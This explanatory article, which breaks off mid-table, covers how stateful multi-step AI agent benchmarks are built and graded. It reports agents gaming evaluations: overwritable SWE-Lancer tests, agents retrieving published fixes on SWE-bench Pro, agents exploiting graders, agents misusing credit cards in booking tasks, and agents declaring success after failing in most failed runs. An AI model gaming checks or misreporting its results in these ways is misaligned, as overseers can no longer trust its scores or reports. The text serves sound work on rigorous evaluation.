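# Evaluating stateful, multi-step AI agents and comparing their scores with single-step benchmarks

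## What makes a test stateful and multi-step

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring attempts at them. Researchers use benchmarks to measure what an AI system can do and to compare systems. The older and simpler form is the single-step benchmark, which many papers call a static benchmark. In this form, a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) answers a question, and a program or a person marks the answer.

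A second form of test, the stateful benchmark, has spread since about 2023. Testers put the system into a working environment, such as a shop's order database or a folder of program code, and give it a job to do. The system looks things up, makes changes, checks the results and continues, sometimes for hundreds of steps. The testers then mark the final state of the environment. Early examples are SWE-bench, in which the system repairs faults in real Python projects, and WebArena, a set of tasks in a web browser. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) added a simulated service desk for shop orders and airline bookings.

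Single-step and multi-step tests both usually produce a percentage, but the two percentages may not be comparable. Suppose a system scores 85% on questions about refund rules and 50% on issuing refunds. It might be bad at applying the rules it knows, the second test might be marked more strictly, or the software around the model might be worse in the second test. Telling these explanations apart requires clearly defined terms.

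### The parts of a test

An agent consists of a model and a harness. The model is the trained network itself, which takes in text and produces text. It keeps nothing from one call to the next, as *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) points out, so other software, the harness, has to hold the record of what has happened so far. The harness also supplies the model's prompts, tools and memory, along with the rules for retrying and stopping. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) reduces the harness to three procedures: one builds the text that the model sees, one executes the model's chosen action and updates the records, and one decides when to stop.

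The agent acts on an environment. *When Agents Fail* (2026) places the environment and the criteria for success outside the harness. State is everything in the environment that persists between steps and can affect later ones, such as files, database records and open pages. A step is one action by the agent and the observation it gets back. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, from the starting state until the agent stops or the harness stops it. The verifier is the code, person or model that decides whether the episode succeeded. The protocol is the full set of rules for the test, covering the tasks, starting state, harness, budget, number of attempts and scoring.

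Sources use these terms differently, so anyone comparing two papers should check the definitions first. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "trial" for an episode and "grader" for a verifier, while *Apodex Discovery* (2026) uses "episode" for a runnable instance of a task rather than an attempt at it. "Benchmark" and "evaluation" also swap meanings between organisations, according to NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI-testing bodies. In *Messier*, Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (2026) pooled results from 30 benchmarks and found that the boundaries between task, environment and verifier differ from one benchmark to another.

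### One train ticket, two tests

Suppose a railway sells a Saver ticket. The passenger can change it once before departure, for a €10 fee plus any difference in fare, but cannot get a refund. Ms Lind paid €40 for the 09:10 train and wants to switch to the 13:10, which costs €46.

In a single-step item, the prompt contains all of this, followed by the question of what she owes. The answer is 10 + (46 − 40) = €16, and the verifier compares the model's figure with 16. Formally, the item consists of an input $x$ and a grading rule $V$; the model produces an output $y$ and the score is $V(y)$. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes the same structure in model training as a degenerate decision process, in which the prompt is the only state and one response ends the episode.

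In the stateful version, Ms Lind asks the agent to move her to the 13:10, charge the card she used before and email a confirmation. Her request includes no prices or rules, but the agent has tools to look them up, change bookings, charge cards and send email. The tools operate on three tables.

| Table | Record | Before | After a successful episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookings | B-207, Lind | 09:10, Saver, 0 changes used | 13:10, Saver, 1 change used |
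| Bookings | B-208, Moreau | 13:10, Flex | 13:10, Flex |
| Payments | P-551, Lind | €40, paid | €40, paid |
| Payments | P-552, Lind | no record | €16, paid |
| Email outbox | Message to Lind | no record | Confirms the 13:10 and the €16 charge |

One successful episode takes seven steps. The agent looks up the booking, opens the fare rules and searches the timetable. It then tries to change the booking and gets an error because a payment is outstanding. It charges €16, repeats the change successfully and sends the email. The arithmetic is the same as in the question, but here the agent made the same call in steps four and six and got different results, because the charge in between had changed the state.

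*ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis et al., 2024) is a benchmark built around dependencies of this sort. In one scenario, a text message fails until the agent turns on the phone's cellular service. In a harder variant, turning on cellular service also fails until the agent turns off low-battery mode, and the user mentions neither setting.

For a formal definition, take the one that Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *STAGE-Claw*, wrote for their benchmark of office chores on a real computer. A task instance is

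$$\mathcal{B} = (q, E_0, G, R, V),$$

where $q$ is the request, $E_0$ the initial environment (the tools and their starting state $s_0$), $G$ the target, $R$ a scoring rubric and $V$ an executable verifier. The agent has access only to $q$ and $E_0$. Its run produces a sequence of states, observations and actions,

$$(s_0, o_0, a_0, \dots, a_{H-1}, o_H, s_H),$$

in which each state $s_t$ is the joint state of all the tools. The agent succeeds if the final state $s_H$ belongs to $S_G$, the set of acceptable final states.

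$S_G$ is a set because many endings are equally good. The confirmation email can have any sensible wording, and the new payment can have any reference number. $S_G$ excludes endings where the agent has done the job but damaged something else. An agent that moved Ms Lind to the 13:10 by deleting Mr Moreau's booking would fail, since Liang and colleagues require the agent to preserve relevant existing state.

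| | Single-step item | Stateful task |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester fixes | The input and the grading rule | The request, tools, starting state and acceptable final states |
| What the agent sees | The whole input at once | The request, then one observation after each action |
| What the agent produces | One output | A sequence of actions, each chosen after an observation |
| What the verifier checks | The output | The final state, sometimes with the agent's messages |
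| In the example | "€16" | Bookings, payments and outbox |

### Reasoning, talking, reading and writing

People apply the word "multi-step" to at least four activities, and a test of one can be a poor guide to another.

A model may write several pages of working before it arrives at €16. This reasoning can be very hard, but it is all part of one answer. The item remains single-step because the model receives nothing from outside while it works.

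Conversation is different, because another party replies. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026) calls a task multi-turn if the user speaks at least twice, and a turn multi-step if the agent makes at least two tool calls within it. A booking agent that asks Ms Lind which afternoon train she prefers, and then quotes her a price, has held a conversation without accessing a database table. Some dialogue tests are a series of single-step items with long inputs, in which the tester takes a recorded conversation and has the model supply the next line. Lu and colleagues object that this cannot assess how an agent would conduct a dialogue itself. They are right, because if the agent would have asked something else in its first turn, the recorded reply answers a question it never asked.

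Some tools only read. Searching the timetable gives the agent new information, which may shape its next search, but leaves the timetable unchanged. Charging a card is a write, because it changes the state. Zhang and colleagues also separate actions that acquire information from actions that modify the environment, and put plain text, which does neither, in a third category. In the Model Context Protocol (2026), a common standard for connecting models to tools, a tool's provider can mark it as read-only, and an unmarked tool is treated as one that may write. The mark is only a hint, and a provider can attach it to a tool that deletes files. Tools that seem only to read can also have side effects. A seat search may hold a seat for ten minutes, and opening an email usually marks it as read. Comparing the state before and after a call is the reliable way to tell whether it wrote anything.

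An agent can also change state indirectly, by telling a user what to do. *τ²-Bench* (2025) includes a phone-support task in which the simulated customer has tools too. The agent advises the customer to switch on mobile data, the customer does so, and the verifier checks the state of the customer's phone.

A task is stateful when earlier steps affect later ones, regardless of how many steps it has. Liang and colleagues require at least three distinct operations per task, which is a sensible minimum for difficulty but does not guarantee that a task is stateful. For example, five fare questions in a row are five separate items if no answer affects the next question.

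### Search agents that keep notes

An agent that answers a question by searching the web is a harder case. It changes nothing on any website and its result is a sentence, but it may build up a store of notes as it works. *Fetch-then-Explore* (2026) describes an agent that saves each page it fetches into a folder for that question and searches the folder later. On one search benchmark, it returned to earlier pages up to 8 to 12 times as often as agents without such a folder. For agents that read long documents, *DocAtlas* (2026) goes further by allowing notes to be attached to the document's index, where later searches use them as hints.

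The two attempts to change Ms Lind's booking suggest asking whether the same call could return something different later because of what the agent did earlier. The answer is yes for a search of the saved folder and no, or almost always no, for an ordinary web search. The distinction between reading and writing also applies within the notebook. In the formula that *SelfMem* (2026) gives for an agent's memory, only write actions update the store.

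There are two reasonable objections to calling this state. One is that it makes the term too broad. Wang and colleagues count the history, the plan and the remaining budget as state, along with files. By that definition, even a timetable search changes the state, since it adds a line to the history and uses some of the budget. Their definition suits the description of a harness, but it would make every multi-step task stateful. The other objection is that notes belong to the agent and not to its surroundings. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* separates internal actions, which include writing to long-term memory, from external ones, and treats a search engine as a stateless, "single-use" environment. On that view, the search agent's notes are part of its memory, and its task is stateless.

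It seems best to count a notebook as state if the agent writes to it and reads from it through tools, but not to count the bare transcript. The search task is then stateful in how it runs, although the verifier still checks only text. It also matters who supplies the notebook. WebArena includes a scratchpad page that every agent can use. When *WebChoreArena* (2025) pointed agents to that page on 169 memory-heavy tasks, GPT-5 used it in 12 and Gemini in 29, with no significant effect on scores. If the notebook comes with the harness instead, the same questions are stateful only for agents whose harness includes one, so statefulness is a property of the protocol and can't be determined from the questions alone.

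### What state does to a measurement

In a stateful task, the agent's actions change its later inputs, whereas a wrong answer to one item on a list of questions leaves the next item unchanged. Suppose the agent cancels Ms Lind's 09:10 booking first, meaning to buy her a new ticket. Saver tickets are non-refundable, so the €40 is lost, there is no booking left to change, and €16 is no longer the right charge. Two agents that began with the same task now face different ones. Anthropic warns that mistakes can spread and compound in this way. The dependence can also help, as when the agent learned from the error at step four that it had to take payment first.

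The result of a task may also be a state of the environment rather than a text. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that reports a booking when the database holds no reservation. To measure the difference this makes, Liang and colleagues rewrote their 40 tasks so that agents described the changes instead of making them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score rose from 59.78 to 66.71 out of 100, and Qwen3.5-Plus's from 59.74 to 64.57. In 7 of the 80 pairings of model and task, execution failed outright in the real environment, and in those cases the description scored 76.57 points higher on average. Those seven pairings more than account for the net difference. With one scored run per task, the size of the gap is uncertain, but a test that accepts descriptions would have missed those failures.

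Finally, the environment can affect the score. A written question has few parts that can fail, whereas the booking task has a database, a payment service, permissions and error messages. If the payment service times out, the failure counts against the agent. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their scores may reflect the harness, the tool wrappers, the operating system's settings and the stability of the machine as well as the model. Among the failed calls they analysed, every failure of a tool for messaging or application state was a runtime error. Before they admit a task, a checking program builds its environment twice from scratch and compares the two. This checks that the starting state is reproducible, but a calendar program that crashes halfway through an episode can still lower a model's score.

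## How success is judged when the result is a changed state

Suppose the verifier compares the railway's tables with the target and passes the agent. A reader of the score will usually conclude that Ms Lind is now booked on the 13:10 and that the agent knows how to change tickets. The first conclusion is wrong if the check was too loose, and the second is wrong if the agent got the right result in a way that takes no skill with tickets.

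Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, turned these two conclusions into conditions and built a checklist around them, the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the capability that the testers want to measure. Outcome validity means that the verifier passes an episode if and only if the agent completed the task. In symbols,

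$$\text{capability} \iff \text{task completed} \iff \text{verifier passes},$$

where the first arrow is task validity and the second is outcome validity. Each arrow can break in two directions.

| | Undeserved pass | Undeserved failure |
|---|---|---|
| Task validity fails | The agent completes the task without the capability, for example by copying a published solution | The agent has the capability but cannot complete the task, for example because a website limits its requests |
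| Outcome validity fails | The verifier passes work that is wrong or unfinished, for example because its tests skip a case | The verifier fails work that is right, for example because it expects one particular wording |

The "if and only if" standard is useful for spotting systematic faults, but it is too strict to apply literally because a capable agent sometimes makes mistakes.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten widely used benchmarks. Seven failed on task validity, seven on outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results. These counts include benchmarks with minor faults, because missing a single item is enough to be counted. MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, failed on task validity only because its prompt leaves out the versions of tools such as Python and PyTorch. Other faults were severe. SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs,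 kept its tests in a password-protected archive that an agent could overwrite without the password. An agent that replaced the tests with ones that always pass would score 100% without doing any of the jobs.

### The agent that does nothing

Some customers in τ-bench, the simulated service desk, ask for things the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the booking, read the rule and decline. The database should end in the same state it started in, and on many of these tasks the verifier checks nothing else. Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that does nothing, and it passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, had scored 35% on the airline tasks. Another trivial agent, which prints the whole database into its reply, passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, because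 on a few more tasks the verifier only checks whether the reply contains a certain string.

Subtracting 38 points from every agent's airline score would be the wrong way to correct for this floor, because a real agent can fail these tasks by granting a request it should have refused. The GPT-4o agent must have failed some of them, since it scored below 38%.

Zhu and colleagues are inconsistent about which condition fails here. Their introduction uses τ-bench as an example of broken task validity, but their detailed assessment gives it full marks for task validity and marks it down on outcome validity. Both readings are defensible. If the task is to leave the database in the right state, task validity fails because the idle agent completed the task without any skill. If the task is to refuse the customer's request, outcome validity fails because the verifier passed an agent that never refused.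 The second description is closer to what a service desk is for. On that description, the benchmark could be repaired by checking the agent's messages for a refusal as well as checking the database.

Under the checklist, every benchmark should include a published score for a trivial agent. Of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues examined, only GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, included anything similar.

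### Comparing the final state with a target

*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) grades only the final state. Agents do office jobs across 47 simulated business applications. In one job, two meetings clash, and the agent has to find the company's priority policy in a spreadsheet, rename the lower-priority meeting and post a summary to a chat channel. Code then checks the records. The order of the agent's calls doesn't matter, and an agent that updates a sales lead five times instead of once gets the same score, at a higher cost. If a job calls for judgement, such as how promising a lead is, the agent must record its decision in a field that the code can read.

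A tester can write such a check for Ms Lind's ticket in two ways. The verifier can compare every table with a complete target, as τ-bench does. This catches any unwanted change, but it also rejects harmless differences, such as a new payment with an unexpected reference number, unless the tester allows for them. Or the verifier can run a list of assertions, such as that booking B-207 is on the 13:10 and that there is a new payment of €16. This tolerates harmless differences but catches only the damage the tester foresaw. An agent that deletes Mr Moreau's booking, B-208, will pass if nobody wrote an assertion about it.

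Shepard and Salimans use assertions, including negative ones that catch unwanted actions. Without the negative ones, an agent could pass a test of whether it emailed the right person by emailing everyone in the company. Kundu (2026) explains in *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed* that Microsoft's ThinkingBox also grades side effects along with the final records. Many older benchmarks don't grade side effects. Zhu and colleagues found that WebArena and OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, check only the parts of the state that the task concerns. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Narayanan (2025) reports on 21,730 episodes from nine benchmarks, where a model-assisted search of the logs found agents misusing credit cards in flight-booking tasks.

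A state check can also rely on an unreliable sign of success. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit security flaws in web applications, and one type of attack works by making the database pause. The verifier searched the database log for the pause command, but the command could appear there without ever running. Zhu and colleagues found that this flaw inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points.

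For programming tasks, the usual check is to run tests on the code the agent leaves behind. One SWE-bench task concerns a plotting library that mishandled missing values when fitting a curve. One agent's patch dropped the missing values from each column separately and raised an error if the columns then had different lengths. The patch passed because the test data had x and y missing in the same rows, but it would still crash on a table in which only x had a missing value.

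### Model judges and partial credit

Code is bad at checking free text, so many testers use another language model as the judge. One WebArena task is to find how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The right answer is 63 minutes, but the judge accepted an agent's answer of 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, which makes 53. Zhu and colleagues recommend measuring a judge's accuracy and consistency in a pilot before relying on it.

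Shepard and Salimans use exact string matches and structural checks rather than judges, partly because they don't want one model's score to depend on another model's output. Exact matching is fair when the instructions specify the text, and Shepard and Salimans report that models often paraphrase text they were told to include. It would be unfair for Ms Lind's confirmation email, where code could instead check only for the new time and the charge.

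Partial credit is easy to get wrong. Suppose the tester in the railway example gives a fifth of the marks for each of the five records that ends up right. An agent that does nothing then scores 40%, because Mr Moreau's booking and the original €40 payment were right from the start. If the tester counts only the three records that should change, the idle agent scores zero, but an agent that charges the €16 and then stops gets a third of the marks even though it has left Ms Lind worse off than before.

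Shepard and Salimans give no partial credit, arguing that businesses don't want half-finished workflows. That is a good reason if the score should predict whether an agent is useful, but a weaker one if it should show progress. The best model in their April 2026 results completed 9.9% of the tasks, so over 90% of its attempts score zero, whether it nearly finished or never started. They also look at how close models get but keep that out of the score, which seems a sensible compromise.

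### Checking the path

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chung, Byun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two different failures that receive the same final score. The agents had to find a colleague's message and react to it with a fire emoji. One never found the message, while the other found it but sent the wrong emoji. To distinguish such failures, Chung and colleagues built WebStep, a benchmark of 1,800 tasks on ten imitation websites. Each site runs on an explicit model of its own states, so the software can translate clicks and keystrokes into meaningful actions such as "opened this product" or "applied this filter".

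Three small agents had similar success rates, and WebStep split each rate into two parts.

| Agent | Found the right item | Finished the task, having found it | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B | 47.3% | 75.0% | 35.7% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 43.3% | 78.6% | 34.4% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 49.2% | 73.9% | 37.1% |

The first two percentages multiply to roughly the third (for Fara, 0.473 × 0.750 is 35.5%). UI-TARS is better at finding things and GUI-Owl at finishing, so their developers should work on different problems, though the differences are only five or six points. Some of WebStep's finer measures also need caution. Chung and colleagues identify the skills an agent fails to use by comparing its moves with one shortest route through the task. They acknowledge that other routes can be valid, so an agent that never uses a filter may have found the item another way.

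*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) checks whether the agent was entitled to the information it used. One question is whether an employee called Morgan could have known on 5 March, from the documents available to them, that a customer was likely to leave. An agent might find a report dated 12 March and answer yes. Even if yes is the right answer, the agent relied on a document Morgan couldn't have seen by then. Flynt calls a correct answer reached this way "state-invalid correct".

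GroundEval scores the answer and the path separately, then combines the scores with weights that depend on the type of question. If the question is whether something never happened, the answer counts for 0.3 and the path for 0.7. An agent that correctly replies "no, nobody wrote a report" without looking in any of the places where a report would be therefore gets at most 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3. In one case study, two leading models acting as judges gave a plausible response 0.85 or more. The agent's log contained no retrieval of the document its answer depended on, and GroundEval scored the response 0.000. Flynt believes that this kind of failure is common, but case studies cannot show how often it happens.

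### Should the path count towards the score?

The main argument for grading only outcomes is that there are usually many good ways to do a job. A tester who prescribes a path will penalise an agent that finds a better one. Customers also pay for outcomes, and a grader that checks them is harder to mislead with a false claim of success. When models failed in AutomationBench, they usually declared success anyway. Opus 4.7 did so in 72% of its failures, GPT 5.4 in 84% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 91%.

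Those figures are a good reason to distrust what the agent says, but they don't count against checking what it did. A path check also doesn't have to set the order of the agent's work. Flynt's rules state which places the agent must search and which documents are off limits, but let it choose the order. Customers also care about some of what the agent does along the way. An agent that reads another passenger's payment records while changing Ms Lind's ticket may still leave every table correct.

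The case for grading the path is that an agent can reach a good outcome by a bad method, which may not work next time. Suppose the agent never opens the fare rules, assumes a €10 fee because that is common, and charges the correct €16. The guess was lucky, and the next passenger's ticket may carry a €15 fee. A defender of outcome grading can answer that the tester should include that passenger too. If the fees vary enough, the guessing agent's score will fall without anyone reading its logs. This is an easy and convincing way to deal with lucky guesses, but it doesn't work for an agent that has found where the answers are kept, because that agent will also pass every variant whose answer is there.

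It makes sense to pass or fail an episode based on its final state, to fail it regardless if the agent took any action on a short list of forbidden ones, and to use the rest of the path for diagnosis. Knowing which actions to forbid is the hard part, as the history of SWE-bench Pro shows.

### Two audits of SWE-bench Pro

In SWE-bench Pro, agents change real software projects and are graded with tests they don't see. In eight months, the pass rate of leading models on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI had recommended the benchmark after finding serious faults in its predecessor, SWE-bench Verified.

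*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports OpenAI's audit of the new benchmark. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken ones (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so they would have missed any faults among the other 445.

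Most of the faults were of four kinds. Three tend to produce undeserved failures: tests that demand details the prompt never mentioned, prompts that leave out whole requirements, and misleading prompts. The fourth, tests that cover too little of the requested feature, produces undeserved passes.

If 30% of the tasks are broken, as estimated, a model that passed every sound task and no broken ones would score only about 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Weak tests explain some of these passes. The agent may also have had access to the published fix, which will pass even a test that demands details the task never stated.

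Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes how Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, had an AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max without telling it which had passed. In 63% of the successful attempts, the agent had retrieved the fix rather than working it out. Usually it found the corrected code on the public web. In other attempts it searched the project's version history, which came with the task and included the later change that fixed the fault. Jain then deleted the history, blocked almost all internet access and ran the benchmark again. Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

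The 63% figure overstates the problem for Opus. The agent both looked up the fix and passed in about 55% of all tasks (0.63 × 87.1%), but its score fell by only 14.1 points in the sealed environment, so it could apparently solve around three quarters of those tasks without looking up the fix. Even the 14.1-point drop may slightly overstate the effect of looking up fixes, since blocking the internet also blocks ordinary documentation.

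The effect on comparisons between models is more worrying, because the drop varied so much. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. On a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 scored 2.8 points higher than Opus 4.6 Max in the open environment but 4.5 points lower in the sealed one.

Looking up a fix can be legitimate. A working programmer would do it, and Jain accepts that for some tests such access is part of the task. Whether it breaks task validity depends on the capability the testers say they are measuring. If they are measuring the ability to fix faults nobody has fixed before, a copied fix is no evidence of it. Developers should also care because models can learn to look up fixes during training. Adams, Patankar and Martin, in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, describe how a model in training at the AI company Poolside gained 20% on SWE-bench Pro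 over a weekend. They traced the gain to version history that nobody had removed.

### A shortcut that got the right answer

The SWE-bench Pro audits came after the benchmark was in wide use. *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, 2026), a guide from the AI model and data host Hugging Face, shows how to look for such faults beforehand. Its example is a small test based on a laboratory task. The agent receives a spectrum of light scattered from graphene, fits curves to the peaks and reports a ratio that indicates how many defects the sample has.

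Before relying on the verifier, the builders wrote a script that skips the fitting and reads off the heights of the peaks. According to PyTorchKR's *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), a Korean summary of the guide, the script matched the expected ratio on all eight tasks. A verifier that checked only the ratio would have given it full marks, so the builders added checks on the fitted values for each peak. Reviewing the answer key, however carefully, would not have revealed this failure of task validity, because every answer was right.

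The logs also helped separate different kinds of failure. Of gpt-oss-120b's 13 failed attempts, 11 left no result file and only two had a wrong fit, so the failure count alone doesn't show that the model is bad at fitting curves.

### Which of these faults are new?

Single-step tests share several of these faults, including mistakes in answer keys. BIRD asks a model to turn a question into a database query, which is close to a single-step task. Zhu and colleagues cite a check that found 11.65% of BIRD's reference queries to be wrong. They estimate that, at that error rate, the top system on the leaderboard could really belong anywhere from first to thirteenth place. The estimate is crude because it assumes that every wrong reference query reverses the verdict. Single-step tests can also have ambiguous questions, overly strict matching and unreliable judges, and a model may have memorised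 the answers in training.

Guessing is an old problem too, but it is harder to see in a stateful test. Anyone can calculate from the format that blind guessing earns 25% on four-option questions, but somebody had to run an agent that does nothing to find out that it earns 38% on τ-bench.

The new faults come from giving the agent an environment to work in. The agent may be able to reach the verifier, as in SWE-Lancer, or find answers left over from another process. KernelBench, a test of code for graphics processors, left the correct results in memory where the agent's program could read them. The environment can also change after release. OSWorld's browser tasks used live websites, and when those sites changed, 13 of 46 tasks broke, which lowered one agent's score in that part of the benchmark by 28 points. Even harmless details can reveal information about the solution. In one task that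 Jain describes, the agent failed to reproduce a bug in a newer copy of the program and inferred that a fix already existed.

Testers can find many of these faults by running a few simple programs before they test any model. A reference solution should pass every task, and if it doesn't, either the task or the verifier is broken. An agent that does nothing should fail every task. So should a script that takes the easiest plausible shortcut, like the one that read off peak heights. These checks won't catch cheating that nobody anticipated, so someone also has to read the logs. NIST, the US standards agency, searched its logs with a language model and had people confirm each case of successful cheating. It found that some agents had obtained solutions and others had exploited the grader.

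## Choosing a protocol that fits the capability

A sound verifier can confirm that Ms Lind has a seat on the 13:10 and that Mr Moreau still has his. The railway may want to know other things, such as whether the agent knows the fare rules, notices a failed payment, or will improve after a month on the job. No single test can measure all of these, and a stateful test is the wrong choice for some of them.

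### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the capability that people say it measures. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers needed tests for things they couldn't observe directly, such as personality. Construct validity is broader than task validity, which concerns whether an agent needs the capability to complete a given task. A test of 100 ticket changes that each take real skill has good task validity, but its score is poor evidence about "customer service" if no customer asks for a refund.

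*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) breaks a benchmark down into a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim about the phenomenon. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer school-level word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right number. A weak connection between any of these parts undermines the claim. The study's 29 reviewers read 445 papers introducing language model benchmarks. About 78% of the papers defined their phenomenon, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, and only 53% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity.

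*Measurement Without Validity* (2026), which applies the psychologists' standards to agents, lists three kinds of such evidence: the test covers the whole capability, not just the easy part; the score agrees with an outside measure, such as performance in real use; and the score correlates with tests of related capabilities but not with tests of unrelated ones.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked the third kind by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks did than like the other bias benchmarks did. In some cases, benchmarks that shared a format ranked models more alike than benchmarks that were supposed to measure the same thing. All 56 were single-turn tests, so the study can't show how much the difference in format between single-step and stateful tests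 affects rankings. But if switching from multiple choice to free text can affect a ranking, switching from answering a question to operating a booking system probably can too.

### From the claim to the protocol

One way to derive a protocol is to imagine two agents that differ only in the capability being tested, then look for a situation in which they would behave differently. For example, one agent might check whether its payments go through, while the other assumes they do. If every payment succeeds, both get the same score. The test therefore needs some payments that fail, and the agent must receive the same reply whether or not a payment worked. Otherwise, the agent that doesn't check could learn about the failure from the reply.

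The tester should vary whatever the capability is supposed to respond to, and fix anything else that could produce the same difference in scores.

| Claim | What must vary | What must stay fixed | Is a single-step test enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent knows a rule | The cases and their wording | The rule and the answer format | Yes |
| It makes the right next decision, given a recorded history | The histories, including some that contain errors | The history and tools that each model sees | Yes, in the form of a replay test |
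| It carries out a long task | The jobs and their starting states | The tools, harness and budget, and the starting state of each job | No |
| It keeps track of changing information | Whether a fact changes, when, and whether anyone announces it | The final facts and the acceptable final states | Only for interpreting a finished record, not for revising work under way |
| It checks whether an action took effect | Whether the action worked | Everything the agent sees up to and including the reply | Partly: it can show whether the next action is a check, but not whether the job ends well |
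| It learns from earlier tasks | The earlier experience | The model, the later tasks and their starting states | No, because the agent has to do the earlier tasks first |

For the first claim, the stateful test is both worse and more expensive. An agent may know that a Saver ticket carries a €10 change fee and still fail to change one because it sent a badly formed request. Bean and colleagues recommend testing such side skills separately so that they don't lower the score for the skill of interest. The tester also has to decide whether to include the rule in the question, since leaving it out tests recall as well as the ability to apply the rule.

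The hard part of evaluating long tasks is controlling the environment. Microsoft, writing about its ThinkingBox test environment, points out that grading by final state works only if the tester controls the starting state and everything that can change it. If a second process can also write to the bookings table, the tester can no longer tell from the table what the agent did.

*MEMTRACK* gives an agent a timeline of office messages, tickets and code changes, some of which contradict each other. The timeline is already complete, so the benchmark is suited to testing whether an agent can work out which facts are current. Testing whether an agent will go back and repair its own work when a fact changes requires a live environment, where the agent has already done work that the change affects.

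### Replay tests

A replay test shows the model a recorded history and grades only its next action. Write the history after $t$ steps as

$$h_t = (q, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_t, o_t),$$

where $q$ is the request and each action $a_i$ has its observation $o_i$. The model proposes $a_{t+1}$, and a grader marks it. Nobody executes the action, so the test is single-step however long the history is.

For example, the successful episode with Ms Lind's ticket can be cut off after step four, where the change request returns an error because a payment is outstanding. A model passes if it next proposes to charge her €16 and fails if it repeats the change request.

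This is a good way to measure a decision because every model faces the same one, whereas in live episodes one model may never get as far as the error. The tester can pick out rare but important moments and doesn't need a working booking system. The tester can also easily change one detail of the history and see whether the decision changes. For example, if the error is changed to show that the train is full, charging the card becomes the wrong move.

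Grading takes some care because several next actions may be reasonable. *FlowState* (2026) reports action accuracy on τ³-Bench, a successor to τ-bench, and explains that this measures agreement with a reference action rather than whether the action was right. A model that first looks up which card Ms Lind used would fail a strict match, even though it has done nothing wrong. Grading against a list of acceptable actions is fairer than using a single reference.

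The main limitation is that somebody else produced the history. If $\pi$ is the agent and $V$ the grader, a replay test estimates

$$\mathbb{E}_{h \sim D_{\text{rec}}}\left[V(h, \pi(h))\right],$$

the average mark over histories from the recording. In live use, the histories come from $D_\pi$, the distribution that the agent's own behaviour creates. An agent that would start by cancelling Ms Lind's non-refundable booking never has to deal with the consequences in a replay test, because the recorded agent didn't cancel. The replayed agent loses one mark for its first action and then continues from a history in which the mistake never happened.

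The replay can also underrate an agent. One that searches the timetable before it looks up the booking may lose a mark at the first step, even though searching first wouldn't lower its score in a live episode.

Testers should add histories that contain mistakes to test whether a model can recover from them. This doesn't show which mistakes the model would make itself, or how often.

### Building on one's own work

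*EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares agents that start from good existing work with agents that must build on their own. The benchmark has 26 programming tasks of 5 to 15 rounds each, for a total of 227 rounds. In each round, the agent receives a new instruction, edits the program and is tested on every requirement still in force. Schmid, in *Evaluating Agents Beyond the First Prompt*, describes a task in which the agent writes a tool for building software. In round 1, the tool must continue with unrelated parts of a build when one part fails. In round 5, it must instead stop at the first failure unless the user asks for the old behaviour. An agent that implemented the old rule in many parts of its code must then find them all.

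Shen and colleagues scored 13 agents in two ways. For the persistent score, MT@4, the agent keeps its own files and conversation from round to round, and an attempt ends at the first failed round. The agent gets four attempts, and a round counts as passed if any attempt passes it. For the single-round score, SR, the testers complete all the earlier rounds with a reference solution, and the agent attempts only the round being scored, once. SR is similar to a replay test in that someone else made the earlier decisions, but the agent takes many live steps within the round.

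| Agent | From the reference solution (SR) | From its own work (MT@4) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 78.9 | 44.0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 76.7 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.4 | 52.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.1 | 4.6 |

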